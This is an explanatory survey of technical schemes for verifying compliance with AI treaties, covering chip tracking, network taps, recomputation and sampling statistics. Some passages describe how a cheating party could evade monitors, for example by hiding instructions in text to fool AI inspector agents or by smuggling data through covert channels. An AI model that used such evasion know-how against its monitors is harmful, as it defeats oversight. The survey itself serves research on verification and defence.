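# Verification tools for AI governance: technical means of checking that rules on training and running AI models are kept

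## What AI verification is and what it has to prove

In AI verification, one party checks a claim about what another party does with AI models and the computers that train and run them. The parties may be a regulator and a company, two competing companies or two rival states. Much of the research uses rival states as its test case because they trust each other least. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) describes a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, adds that the check must keep each side's most important secrets safe. This condition causes much of the technical difficulty.

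States can make promises about AI without any such check. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Such a promise gives neither government a way to tell whether the other is keeping it. This may matter a good deal for more demanding rules. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on how far states can verify it.

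Verification differs from evaluation, which tests what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. A verifier wants to know whether the test ran on the right model, and whether the developer has other models that nobody tested. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that someone with a perfect set of tests could still be unable to run them confidentially, or not know about a hidden model that needs testing. Their RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, had not yet gone through formal peer review.

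Software engineers also use "verification" in a narrower sense, to mean a mathematical proof that a technical claim about a program is true, given certain assumptions. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) instead focuses on claims that evidence and argument can show to be likely or unlikely. Most later work on AI verification has the same aim, even where it uses cryptographic proofs as tools. Verification in this sense gives a degree of confidence, and the verifier has to decide whether, say, 90% is enough.

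### The two parties and the record between them

The field borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose computers are examined, and the verifier is the party that examines them. Researchers usually assume that the prover is what Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calls a covert adversary, a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still appear to comply. The verifier can therefore put little weight on any evidence that the prover could forge, and the prover may have a state's hackers and engineers working for it.

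The prover's computers do two main kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training makes or changes a model by processing large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it behaves. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Most AI chips can do both, so owning them doesn't show which one the prover is doing.

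Verification normally starts from a declaration, the prover's own record of its chips and what they did. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, a full declaration would include model weights, code, and training and usage data. No company or state would hand these to a rival, so many designs use hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A prover can give the verifier a hash today and keep the file. In a dispute or spot check months later, the prover has to produce a file that matches the hash, and only the original will. A match shows only that the record has not changed since the hash was made. The record may have been false from the start, so the verifier needs other evidence to check whether it is true.

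Baker and colleagues divide the problem by what could be wrong with a declaration. It might misstate what the chips did, or accurately describe something the rules forbid. It might also omit some of the work done in a data centre the verifier knows about, or omit a whole data centre. Verification of a broad claim, such as "this country is not training any model above the agreed size", fails if the verifier misses any one of these problems. A prover who wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be discovered, so the system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. This is one reason designs combine several layers of technical and human checks.

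### Three claims and the evidence for each

Narrower claims need less verification. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a 2026 article by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm building a pilot system, gives three examples. It stresses that companies and governments still have to say which claims matter most to them.

One claim that may need checking is that a given set of chips runs only inference. A state might make this claim if it had agreed to stop large training runs but wanted to keep selling services from its existing models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, lists three sources of evidence in its *Summary*: logs of chip activity, a rerun of part of the logged work on computers that both sides trust, and outside signals such as power draw and network traffic.

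The claim is hard to establish because it is negative. A thousand genuine inference records do not rule out a training run on the same chips at night. The rerunning approach deals with this by accounting for the chips' time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a workflow in which the verifier stores hashes of the data that pass in and out of a cluster, later picks some of them, and has the matching work run again to see whether it gives the same hash. After enough matches, the verifier can conclude that the declared work took place. It can also conclude that the cluster had no spare time or capacity for anything else, but only if it knows how much work the cluster could have done. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead treats the problem as a statistical test on power readings, in which the verifier judges whether the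 readings better fit a facility running its declared workload or one where a training run has replaced the inference.

Amodo's second example is the claim that the model now serving users is the one that passed certain tests. At the time of the test, the verifier needs a hash of the weights and some assurance that the test ran on those weights. During deployment, it needs assurance that the model's answers come from weights with the same hash, perhaps by rerunning a sample of the answers. This would catch a cheat that MIRI describes, in which a developer submits a weaker model for testing and deploys a stronger one. Since any change to the weights changes the hash, the parties would also have to agree on what happens when the developer updates its model.

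Baker and colleagues explain that a verifier can't rely on opening an account and querying the product, because some deployments are not public and a dishonest operator might recognise the test questions and answer them with a different model. Even if a hash links the deployed model to the tested one, that link is only as informative as the test, and MIRI thinks AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them.

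The remaining example is proving that training follows agreed code and data. The prover has to keep a transcript of the training run, with the code, the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals. The verifier needs a way to tie the transcript to the actual chips, and must then rerun parts of the training to check that each copy of the weights leads to the next, and finally review the contents against the rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses a limit on synthetic data, meaning text that AI models produced. Inspectors could run AI-text detectors over the training data, but the methods for proving that these data and no others produced the model need more research before anyone can use them. Whether a verifier can check a rule also depends on how precise the rule is. Baker and colleagues think a verifier could check a rule covering 90% of a large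 model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because adding a few forbidden documents takes very little computing.

### Why most designs monitor the chips

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an inspector who stands next to a computer learns almost nothing about what it is computing. Most proposals still centre on hardware, because it is the one ingredient of AI that a verifier can count. Brundage and colleagues called it "uniquely governable", at least in principle, since a chip performs a finite and known number of operations per second and has to be made from physical materials. Ideas, data, code and finished models, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy. Electricity can also be measured, but Baker and colleagues see its many other uses as a problem.

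The supply of advanced AI chips is also concentrated. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, and few firms have the computing power to build leading models. A system that tracks chips from the factory would therefore need the cooperation of relatively few parties.

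A verifier that has counted the chips in a prover's facilities can multiply that number by the chips' speed and by the hours in a month to get the most work the prover could have done there that month. Subtracting the work the verifier has confirmed gives an upper limit on hidden work in those facilities. No comparable calculation exists for data or algorithms.

The approach has limited coverage. Baker and colleagues analyse only activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, and smaller projects can fall within the margin of error. Shavit concedes that once someone has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. The thresholds will also become outdated. As chips improve and algorithms need fewer operations, a model that once required a conspicuous data centre will require only an ordinary one. For this reason,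 Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to oversee the newest capabilities while defences catch up, and doubt that it could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely.

### The papers of 2020 and 2023

Much of this reasoning goes back to two papers. Brundage and 58 colleagues from universities, companies and think tanks published one of them in April 2020, after a 2019 workshop. They argued that AI developers had adopted many ethical principles, but outsiders could not check whether developers followed them. They asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements precise enough to be false and open to evidence, and recommended ten ways to support such claims. Four were institutional (outside audits, for example), three concerned software and three hardware. They were mainly interested in whether users, regulators and competitors could believe a developer. They discussed arms control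 in an appendix, where they described their hardware ideas as exploratory.

In 2023, Shavit turned the hardware idea into a specific design that covered only training. At random moments, chips would save a hash of the weights held in their memory. The prover would keep a transcript of each training run and would have to show that the training it records produces the weights behind each hash. Governments would track chips from the factory so that inspectors could pick some at random, read their stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

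Shavit also worked out how many chips the inspectors would need to examine. Suppose that the part of a training run beyond the permitted limit takes 115,000 days of work on an H100, an Nvidia chip then at the leading edge. Spread over a year, that is about 315 chips. If the prover owns 100,000, a chip picked at random has roughly a 0.3% chance of having taken part. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that did take part has a 95% chance of holding at least one incriminating hash from any given 30 days. Multiplying the two gives x, the chance that a single inspection exposes the run, which is still about 0.3%. The chance that n inspections all miss is (1 − x)ⁿ, so to catch the run with probability p the verifier needs

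n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − x)

For p = 90%, this comes to about 770 inspections a year. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require around 24,000, while a run about thirteen times larger than the one in the example would require only 60. The design is therefore practical for very large training runs but not for small ones.

The calculation assumes that the chips save accurate snapshots, or at least that an inspector would notice if they did not. Shavit acknowledged that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features, and that no reliable method could distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. He presented the paper as a list of problems to solve. Later researchers have extended the approach to inference.

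### Three ways for a check to fail

A check can miss a violation, flag work that the rules allow, or leak the prover's secrets. Designers can usually reduce one of these risks only by increasing another.

Verifiers have to trade off missed violations against false alarms because measurements are noisy. AI chips do not always give exactly the same output when they repeat a calculation, so a verifier who reruns work has to tolerate small differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that a cheating prover can plausibly blame discrepancies on this natural variation. A stricter tolerance removes that excuse, but honest provers start to fail the check unless the noise itself can be removed.

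The rule a verifier uses to raise an alarm matters in the same way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a detector examines the electric current feeding a chip in short windows of time, and an alarm begins only when three out of five consecutive windows look wrong. If each window had a 1% chance of a false flag and the windows were independent, the chance of three or more false flags in a given five would be about one in 100,000. Neighbouring windows tend to resemble each other, so the real gain is probably smaller. The rule also delays alarms and can miss a violation that lasts only a window or two. The study measures false alarms per monitored hour and the share of time spent in alarm, which both help in judging how the method would scale. A rate of one false alarm per thousand hours on each chip would mean a hundred every hour across 100,000 separately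 monitored chips.

False alarms also put secrets at risk. Baker and colleagues list what a verifier could do with an ambiguous finding: ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive measures, demand a temporary pause, or impose partial penalties. Most of these expose more of the prover's business or interrupt it, even if the prover is innocent. One protection is to let only a "pass" or "fail" leave the place where the checking happens, though this gives the verifier little information for interpreting a strange result. The prover may also want to read the verifier's tests in advance to check that they extract nothing improper, but Baker and colleagues warn that this would make the tests easier to cheat.

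If states do not trust any of the monitoring, they still have cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions two: giving rivals full visibility into what the chips are running, or disconnecting the chips and letting the rivals' inspectors confirm that the power is off. Disconnection would be hard to fake and would reveal little about anyone's models, but it would also end all permitted inference on those chips and the income from it.

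## Design studies: the layers of a system and one design in detail

Most research on AI verification consists of design studies, which set out on paper how a system might operate, what equipment it would need and how a cheater might get around it. Three surveys from 2024 and 2025 cover the problem as a whole, and several designs from 2026 describe in more detail how to check a single data centre.

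### What the surveys assume and recommend

In a 2025 RAND paper, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. In one layer, security features inside AI chips could log a chip's activity and produce attestations (signed statements about the software or model it is running). Two layers use devices outside the chips. Network taps copy the data travelling along a data centre's cables, and analog sensors measure physical signals such as power use. In both cases, secure computers then compare the evidence with the prover's declaration. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

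The layers have different weaknesses. Features inside the chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the verifier may not trust the company that made the chips, and states might have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure. Some taps and sensors could work with existing chips, although the strongest kinds of tap need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so states could start them soonest. It is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

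Baker and colleagues describe the layers as "largely independent" and think a full version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself. The benefit of combining layers depends on how independent they are. Suppose three layers each miss a certain violation 20% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if a single shared fault causes the misses, all three miss it 20% of the time. Taps and analog sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their evidence, so a prover who corrupted those computers might defeat both layers.

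Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. One open problem, central to the approach, is how a verifier can use the data passing between the chips in a cluster to confirm that the cluster ran the claimed work and nothing else.

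In their Oxford Martin report, Harack and colleagues start from pessimistic assumptions about how difficult verification will be, and compare types of agreement by how well states could verify them. They still think states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one scheme they describe, states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a separate "mutually verified" data centre to analyse the evidence without exposing secrets. Harack and colleagues are less optimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, especially weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles. Data centres are easier to inspect because they stay in one place and their owners have fewer reasons than armies do to keep inspectors out.

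Scher's 2024 report for MIRI covers three goals: finding the computers that states use for AI, confirming that known computers are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that model evaluation results are authentic. The report uses these goals mainly to illustrate the available methods. A better agreement might require developers to make a convincing case that a project is safe before it goes ahead, but researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to say what such a case should contain.

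According to the surveys, much of the ideal technology does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues list the research that would fill the gaps. Scher suggests that states could often make up for missing technology by giving each other more access, for example by letting inspectors into data centres. This could make an agreement possible sooner. But an inspector learns little from looking at a computer, so useful access would often have to include logs, code or staff, which are what the prover most wants to protect. Inspections are therefore a better substitute for technology when the two sides are willing to reveal a good deal to each other.

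### The verification plan in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 proposal from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, assumes that they would be. It is a long scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. The nonprofit calls its recommended course "Plan A". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers think that people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

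Much of the plan's technical verification is meant to show that a data centre does only inference. AI data centres usually have two networks. The frontend network carries users' questions and the model's answers. The much faster backend network connects racks of chips so that they can train a model together. Plan A would physically remove the backend network. It would also wipe the racks' memory from time to time, tap the remaining traffic, and rerun a sample of the work to confirm that it came from an approved model running approved code.

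Removing the backend would achieve little if the chips could send the same data over the frontend, so the verifier would also need to limit the frontend's speed. At 10 megabytes per second, which is plenty for text, a rack would take about 28 hours to send an update to all the weights of a trillion-parameter model (one terabyte, at one byte per weight). Ordinary training exchanges such updates continually. Some training methods compress the updates and exchange them much less often, but there is little public evidence on how well they work for the largest models. Wiping the memory would make these methods harder to use, because a rack would lose any progress it had not yet sent elsewhere.

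The plan's supporters expect all this to be cheap. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview about the plan, puts the initial hardware cost at single-digit billions, with verification adding perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. It also says about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. These are the supporters' own estimates for a system nobody has built. If an agreement slows the open projects a great deal, even a fairly slow secret project can get ahead of them.

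Under Plan A, the parties would reveal more to each other than under most other proposals. By default, each side could see most of the other's AI work, so a leak from the verification equipment would do less damage. The plan also connects verification to enforcement. If the agreement collapsed, a rival could use kill switches to destroy chips installed since the agreement began, or could destroy data centres that the parties had deliberately built in third countries. Baker and colleagues are warier of equipment that serves both purposes, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Amodo would like many teams to build systems for verifying specific claims, so that governments have more than one plan to choose from.

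### One request, from the tap to the verdict

A more detailed design comes from MIRI, where Naci Cankaya works on technical governance. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes equipment that rival states could add to existing data centres, and assumes that the parties reveal as little as possible. The working paper, dated 23 June, is a draft, and Cankaya asks security experts to find its mistakes. The design is also called "Glass Perimeter" because glass fibre forms the boundary between the two sides' electronics.

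Cankaya wants states to be able to install the system within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. He also wants it to detect what he considers the hardest violation to catch, the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud. A system that could detect this by rerunning work could also detect unapproved models and secret training. He therefore thinks the verifier needs evidence that identifies each piece of work, because totals, such as the amount of computing that went into a model, provide too little information.

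When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the question travels to a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips that can communicate with the outside world only through a monitored cable. The answer returns along the same cable. A network tap on the cable receives a continuous stream of data that includes the question, the answer, other users' messages and the files that the operators load onto the machines. It cuts this stream into slices and computes a hash of each one. The tap deliberately doesn't detect where one message ends and the next begins, because a device that doesn't interpret its input can consist of fixed circuits, with no software for an attacker to exploit.

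Only the hashes leave the building. The prover might worry that the verifier's tap would hide stolen data among them, so the prover gets a copy of everything the tap sends and checks that the hashes match those it computes from its own records. The tap does not send the time of each slice, because the last few digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, each party makes its own record of when the hashes arrive. The prover keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists the work that each group of hashes represents and serves as the prover's declaration in this design. A false entry would fail if the verifier later chose to check it.

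By this point the prover can no longer change its account, and it does not know which parts the verifier will check. Later, the verifier picks a random sample of hashes and sends them over a one-way link into a verification cluster, a sealed set of computers inside the prover's data centre. The prover has to supply the data behind those hashes, the model's weights and the technical details needed to repeat the calculation.

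Each side has its own computers in the cluster, and they all run the same checks. They confirm that the data match the hashes, put the question and answer back together, and run the model on the question again. If the new answer matches the recorded one, the declared work did produce that answer. The computers must then check whether the work was allowed. If the rule is a list of approved models, they only need to compare hashes. Deciding whether someone used the model for a forbidden purpose takes judgement. Cankaya suggests that other AI models, which he calls inspector agents, could read the material and give a verdict. A cheater might try to fool them by hiding instructions in the text, but the verifier can check old records again with better software, so the cheater would also have to fool future inspectors.

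If the computers agree that the work was allowed, the cluster releases only the hashes that the verifier asked about and the fact that they passed. If they agree on a violation, the verdict can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. Cankaya also describes three ways a check can break down. The prover fails outright if it cannot produce data that match a hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and the parties have to investigate. If the two sides' computers disagree, the cluster releases no verdict and the parties investigate why the computers disagree.

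This last rule protects the prover's secrets, but either side could abuse it. A guilty prover could program its computers to reject any finding against it, so that every real violation looked like a malfunction. A dishonest verifier could cause disagreements on purpose and learn one bit of information from each, since the absence of a verdict also conveys information. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate. He leaves open what an investigation would involve, which is partly a political question and heavily affects how well the system deters violations.

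### Why each side brings its own computers

Cankaya advises researchers to give a much lower priority to building one computer that both sides trust. Having one would be simpler, but nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden sabotage. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only its dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. This adds no parts and leaves the layout the same, and even an electron microscope is very unlikely to reveal the change. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

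His alternative is to have each side trust only its own computers. A third party would provide another set, bringing the cluster to at least three sets. The verifier can believe a verdict because its own computers helped reach it. The prover can let the verifier's computers handle its secrets because they can send data out only through channels that the prover watches.

The only shared parts are simple optical ones. A fibre splitter, made of fused strands of glass, sends an identical copy of a signal to each side. It contains no electronics, so inspectors can examine it under a microscope or take one away to a laboratory without warning. Outgoing messages then pass through a gateway the prover controls. The gateway converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and can send the message on after a random delay. This removes anything the verifier's computer might have hidden in the timing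 or properties of the light. The verifier may suspect the gateway of changing the message, so another splitter returns a copy of the final version to the verifier's computer for comparison.

The verifier may also be unable to make its own AI chips. Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, and Cankaya assumes that a state will distrust any chip from outside its borders. He therefore divides the work between two devices. A simple device that the verifier trusts sends the inputs to a powerful chip that the verifier does not trust, but withholds the prover's claimed answer. Without that answer, the powerful chip cannot fake a match and has to do the calculation. A sabotaged chip could still give wrong answers and make honest work fail the check, which is one more reason to have several sets of computers.

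*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya wrote with four colleagues, applies the same principle to the tap, whose hashes are checked without a processor that both sides have to trust. Both designs still require some trust, and guards and inspectors have to control who enters the building, what they touch and how the cables run. The verification cluster needs especially strict protection because it brings the verifier's machines into contact with the prover's weights and customer data. Cankaya thinks even a leak of a few bits could matter. The cluster might fill only three racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre, but a country with many data centres would need either many clusters or a safe way to move its secrets to a shared one.

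### Why the design suits inference better than training

Inference naturally divides into small, separate requests, each with a question, an answer and a fixed set of weights. The verifier can rerun one request without knowing anything about the others. The chips that work together on a request can all sit in one pod, so their fastest communications stay inside it. The tap only has to handle what enters and leaves the pod, which is mostly text and files.

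Training has no such boundary, because the chips constantly exchange updates and a large run may use every chip in a data centre. The verifier could treat the whole cluster as one pod, but would then learn little about what was happening inside. Otherwise it would need taps on the much faster backend cables. Cankaya expects these to be practical only if they sample the traffic instead of recording all of it. They might also have to split the light in the cables at speeds where nobody has yet shown that splitting works reliably under realistic conditions. Amodo is investigating whether it does.

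Training is also harder to rerun. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced and other numbers that the training software keeps. For a model with a trillion parameters, these take up several terabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for a typical question and answer. The verification cluster has to load all of this data and repeat a calculation that may originally have used thousands of chips.

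A system that checks only inference can still detect some training. If a prover secretly trains a new model and uses it to answer questions, the answers will not match a rerun with the approved weights. If the prover tries to send the new weights out through the tapped cable, the traffic will not match any approved request. Cankaya's earlier note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, recommended starting with a demonstration on inference alone. This would be enough to test the claim that a data centre does only inference, but checking rules about how developers train their models would have to come later.

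### How many checks the verifier needs

The cost of the system depends mainly on how much work the verifier has to rerun. Suppose that a fraction p of all requests break the rules, that the verifier chooses n requests at random, and that a check always recognises a violation. By the same reasoning as in Shavit's calculation for chip inspections, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

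If the verifier finds no violations in n checks, it can conclude with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, because a larger p would produce that result less than 5% of the time. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is roughly −3.) So 300 checks without a failure suggest that violations make up less than 1% of the work, and 3,000 lower the limit to 0.1%. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so 300 checks give the same percentage whether the prover handles a million requests or a billion.

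Small shares of illicit requests are much harder to rule out. If one request in 10,000 is illicit, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including one. The verifier would need 30,000 checks for a 95% chance. The following table gives the results for different numbers of checks, and its last column assumes that a check recognises only half of the violations it examines.

| Checks without a failure | Upper limit on violations (95% confidence) | Chance of catching 1 in 10,000 | The same, if checks recognise half |
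|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 26% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 63% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 95% | 78% |

The upper limits assume perfect checks. If each check has an independent 50% chance of recognising a violation, the limit doubles to about 6/n, and the verifier needs 600 checks to get the assurance that 300 perfect ones would provide. That is manageable, but the problem is much worse if the check always recognises some types of violation and never recognises others. A prover who discovers which type goes unnoticed can stick to it, and no number of checks will help. This could easily happen with inspector agents, since the prover can practise on similar AI models until it finds a disguise that works. Violations of a rule about approved models would be harder to disguise, because the check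 compares hashes.

A small percentage can also be a large number of requests. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. One in 10,000 of those would be 1.7 million requests, which may be enough for a propaganda campaign or a series of cyberattacks. To limit violations to 1,000 requests a day with the same confidence, the verifier would have to check about 51 million requests, or 0.3% of the total. That is far more than 300, though it might still be feasible.

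Requests also differ in size. If a violation consists of a few enormous jobs, a sample that gives every request the same chance will probably miss it, even if those jobs use a substantial part of the computing power. The verifier could correct for this by making each request's chance of selection proportional to the computing it required. Cankaya points out that the verifier could also check single steps within an answer instead of whole answers, which would give it more samples for the same effort.

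The longer a violation continues, the more likely the verifier is to detect it. At 300 checks a day, the verifier would reach 30,000 in 100 days, and would then have a 95% chance of having caught a prover who broke the rules with one request in 10,000 throughout. A prover who did so for only one day would have a 97% chance of escaping detection. Whether a 3% risk would discourage anyone depends on the penalty. Cankaya adopts a standard condition from cryptography, under which cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. With a 3% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 33 times the gain. Such a penalty would be hard to impose on a state that believes cheating would give it a decisive military advantage.

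More checks also produce more false alarms. If one honest request in 1,000 fails its check because of a technical fault, a verifier who makes 300 checks has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, and a verifier who makes 30,000 can expect about 30. The rate of honest failures therefore has to be far below the rate of violations the verifier hopes to find, and only experiments can show whether reruns are reliable enough.

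### Work that never crosses the tap

All of these figures cover only the work that the tap records. If 300 checks at one data centre find nothing, the verifier still does not know whether the prover has kept a second data centre secret. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, Cankaya and his colleagues explicitly leave undeclared compute outside the scope of their method, along with the question of which work the rules should allow. A verifier would have to look for hidden sites by other means, such as chip records, satellite images and whistleblowers.

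Even in a monitored building, chips can do work that the tap does not detect. They might keep the results of a secret calculation in memory until someone finds a way to extract them. A prover could try to send data through radio waves, sound or small changes in the power supply. Cankaya thinks it would be much easier to reduce this hidden traffic to less than a kilobit per second than to stop it completely. He proposes filters on the power lines, enclosures, and jammers that drown out radio signals. A memory test could remove stored results. In this test, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and checks that the data are still there.

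With a limit of one kilobit per second, sending out a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years, so nobody could steal or export a secretly trained model in this way. But the limit would still allow about 11 megabytes a day, enough for more than a million words of plain text. A prover could have a forbidden model write software for a cyberattack, or solve a research problem, and send out the answer in minutes. Cankaya lists as an open question what kinds of secret work would be possible at a given speed. The answer probably depends on whether the agreement mainly restricts producing new models or using existing ones.

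*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* makes this kind of limit the design's main purpose. All traffic passes through a device that the verifier controls, which records hashes or similar commitments to the encrypted data. The prover must later show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs would have predicted a randomly chosen output. If the calculation gives a token (a word or part of a word) a probability q, the token leaves −log₂(q) bits of information unexplained, by the usual measure. A token with a probability of 99% leaves about 0.015 bits, so a billion such tokens could hide a message of nearly two megabytes. Small differences between the original run and the rerun do not invalidate the check, as they could in a simple pass-or-fail test. They only raise the amount of data that the prover might have smuggled out, and the parties can decide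 in advance how much they will accept.

### Whether the parts would work together

A design study can identify an attack and propose a defence, but it cannot show that the defence works against people who have the time and money to defeat it. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build a copy of the verification system, practise attacking it in secret, and then use only attacks that had succeeded repeatedly. He argues that this would still be difficult because the attacker would have to get past every layer at once, on every attempt. That argument is reasonable if the layers fail for different reasons. They appear to in the design, but when built they might share a supplier, a power source or a team of inspectors.

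The parts also depend on one another. For example, how well the tap works depends on how accurate the reruns are, because a prover can hide data in the small differences the verifier has to tolerate between an answer and its rerun. The system could therefore leak data through ordinary traffic even if the tap performed perfectly in its own tests, and testing each component separately would not reveal the problem.

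Some components do not exist yet. Cankaya's taps need an "active warden", a device that removes hidden messages from the timing and labelling of network traffic. The most advanced one he knows of is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and he thinks a treaty would probably need a version built into fixed circuits, which nobody has made. He also does not know exactly what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, and his cost estimate for the taps assumes that the total is at most about 100 times the traffic from users' requests. He has not settled how the two sides would install and power the equipment, or how they would send an alarm that neither could block.

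One response is to require less of the first systems. In a comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute*, the forum version of Cankaya's paper, a reader argued that an early system only needs to detect enough to raise a warning, not prove what every chip is doing, and that rough methods of telling one type of work from another could do that. Such a system would be easier to build, but a warning is of limited use unless the parties can check whether it was justified. A more direct response is to build the full design on a small scale and pay people to break it. Amodo wants an independently funded red team, a group that plays the attacker, to have authority over the test plan and to publish its results even if the system fails.

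## Experiments on rerunning a model's work to check it

Rerunning declared work, or recomputation, is a simple check only if honest work gives the same result each time, and with AI models it often doesn't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely next word. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs on a GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of AI chip) differed from the first run. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the differences that arise in honest work, and more recently to remove them.

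### Why the same question can get different answers

Rerunning a model's work can give a different result, mainly because of rounding. A computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits than this, but one answer from a large model can involve trillions of additions, which the chip divides among many circuits working in parallel.

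The order of these additions depends partly on how busy the server is. Servers usually process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the arithmetic differently depending on the batch size. The type of chip and the software version also affect the order.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few sections of the network, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, changing the result much more than the rounding alone would. In some systems, the choice of expert also depends on which other requests are in the batch.

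Most AI products choose words partly at random. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software picks one at random, favouring high scores. The random numbers come from a formula with a starting value, the seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them exactly. Even then, small rounding differences between runs can change which token is picked when two nearly tie. One run might begin "Yes, although" and another "Yes, because", after which the two answers have little in common.

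To avoid this problem, the verifier feeds the model the question together with the prover's recorded answer, instead of having it write a new one. The model computes the scores for every position in a single pass, so the verifier can check each token given the text that actually came before it. This is also typically three to five times faster than writing the answer, because the chip can process all the tokens at once.

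### Checking answers despite the noise

Karvonen and colleagues developed a method, Token-DiFR, that measures how far each token departs from what the rerun predicts. Popular inference software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the verifier can add the same random numbers and calculate

δ = (total for the token the verifier would have picked) − (total for the token the prover reported)

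If the two tokens are the same, which was the case for over 98% of tokens in the experiments, δ is zero. If the verifier's token has a total of 12.31 and the prover's has 12.30, rounding could easily explain the gap, but it would be a much less likely explanation if the prover's total were 9. Since even honest runs occasionally produce a large gap, the verifier caps extreme values and averages δ over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

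The researchers tested three openly available models: Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters each, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens each. The honest runs used two types of Nvidia GPU, the A100 and the newer H200, and sometimes split the model across four GPUs.

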